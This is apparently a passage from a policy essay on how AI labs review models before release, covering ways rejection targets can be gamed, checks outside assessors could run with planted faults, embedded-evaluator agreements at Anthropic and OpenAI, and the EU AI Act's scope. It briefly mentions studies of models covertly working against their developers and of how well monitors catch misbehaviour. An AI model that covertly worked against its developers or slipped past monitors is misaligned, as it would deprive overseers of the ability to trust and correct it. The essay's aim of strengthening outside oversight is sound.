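A lab can meet a target for rejections without improving its reviews. If managers at the lab that approves 57 of its 60 candidates require reviewers to decline 15%, teams can submit eight hopeless candidates that they would otherwise have withdrawn. Reviewers then decline 11 of 68, or 16%, and the lab releases the same 57 models as before. Reviewers might also reject fit candidates near the end of the year to reach the target. Managers should instead investigate an unusual rejection rate and set targets only for measures that are harder to fake, such as the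 share of planted faults that reviewers stop, together with the share of sound planted candidates that they approve.

### What outsiders could check

An outside assessor could learn a lot without repeating the whole review. The simplest check is to submit a dummy candidate and see what the tool does when nobody responds. The assessor could also check whether each test's limits changed after the results arrived, read a sample of decisions alongside the original objections, and look at how past holds ended. It would be better still for the assessor to run the planted cases, because a lab that writes its own test can make it easy.

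Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, which is a general reason to test whether a review tool biases decisions. The main recent external testing arrangements, however, focus on the models and the company's research.

Anthropic has the broadest arrangement for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*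 (2026) reports that the company can't veto publication. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based only on the company's internal report, but it removed nothing.

The closest Anthropic has come to including the release process is a September commitment by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which could cover how the company approves a model. But METR's first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed of AI research at the company. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers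 move faster. That reason would rarely apply to a review tool's default setting, so findings about the tool should be easier to publish.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, the two groups have shared a research centre, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are good reasons to want a regulator or a second assessor as well as METR. They matter less for checks that require little judgement, such as whether the tool releases a model when a review times out.

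OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements' purpose as independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The subjects in the table come from that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

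| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Possible use in a release review |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, tests or internal use | Shows whether the evidence could miss this behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | May explain a fault that tests detect |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitors detect misbehaviour | Shows what existing tests and monitors missed |
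| Transluce | The scope and quality of internal alignment tests | Shows whether reviewers receive good evidence |

All four could improve the evidence that reviewers see, but none has the release decision or the review tool as its stated subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of a release review happens in conversation, so an assessor studying one under the same terms would depend heavily on the tool's logs.

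In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge doesn't specify whether these auditors or evaluators would examine release reviews. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with more.

Auditors also need a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly verify or refute. Claims about a review process are easier to write. A lab could state that no model goes into use without a recorded decision, that nobody on the launch team votes, and that reviewers stopped a given share of planted faults last year. An auditor could confirm all of these claims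 without knowing whether the models are safe.

Findings also need to reach people who can act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its results have little influence on decisions. A lab could require someone to answer an assessor's objections before approval, as it does with its own testers' concerns, but executives might then start to treat a lack of objections as the assessor's approval.

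### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, but it concerns the people who oversee a high-risk AI system in use, such as an official who checks an AI system's advice on asylum claims. It doesn't regulate a lab's release review. Systems count as high-risk if they are part of certain regulated products or if companies or public bodies use them in sensitive areas, including education and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A tool that helps a lab decide whether to release a model would not normally qualify.

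The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 14 in the listed sensitive areas, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current law before relying on either set of dates.

Laux and Ruschemeier's article is still useful to anyone who wants to regulate review tools, because they warn that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular system when, as often happens, nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Planted cases avoid part of this problem, because whoever plants the fault knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Such standards could require companies to test their human overseers with planted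 errors, as long as someone outside the company chooses the errors.
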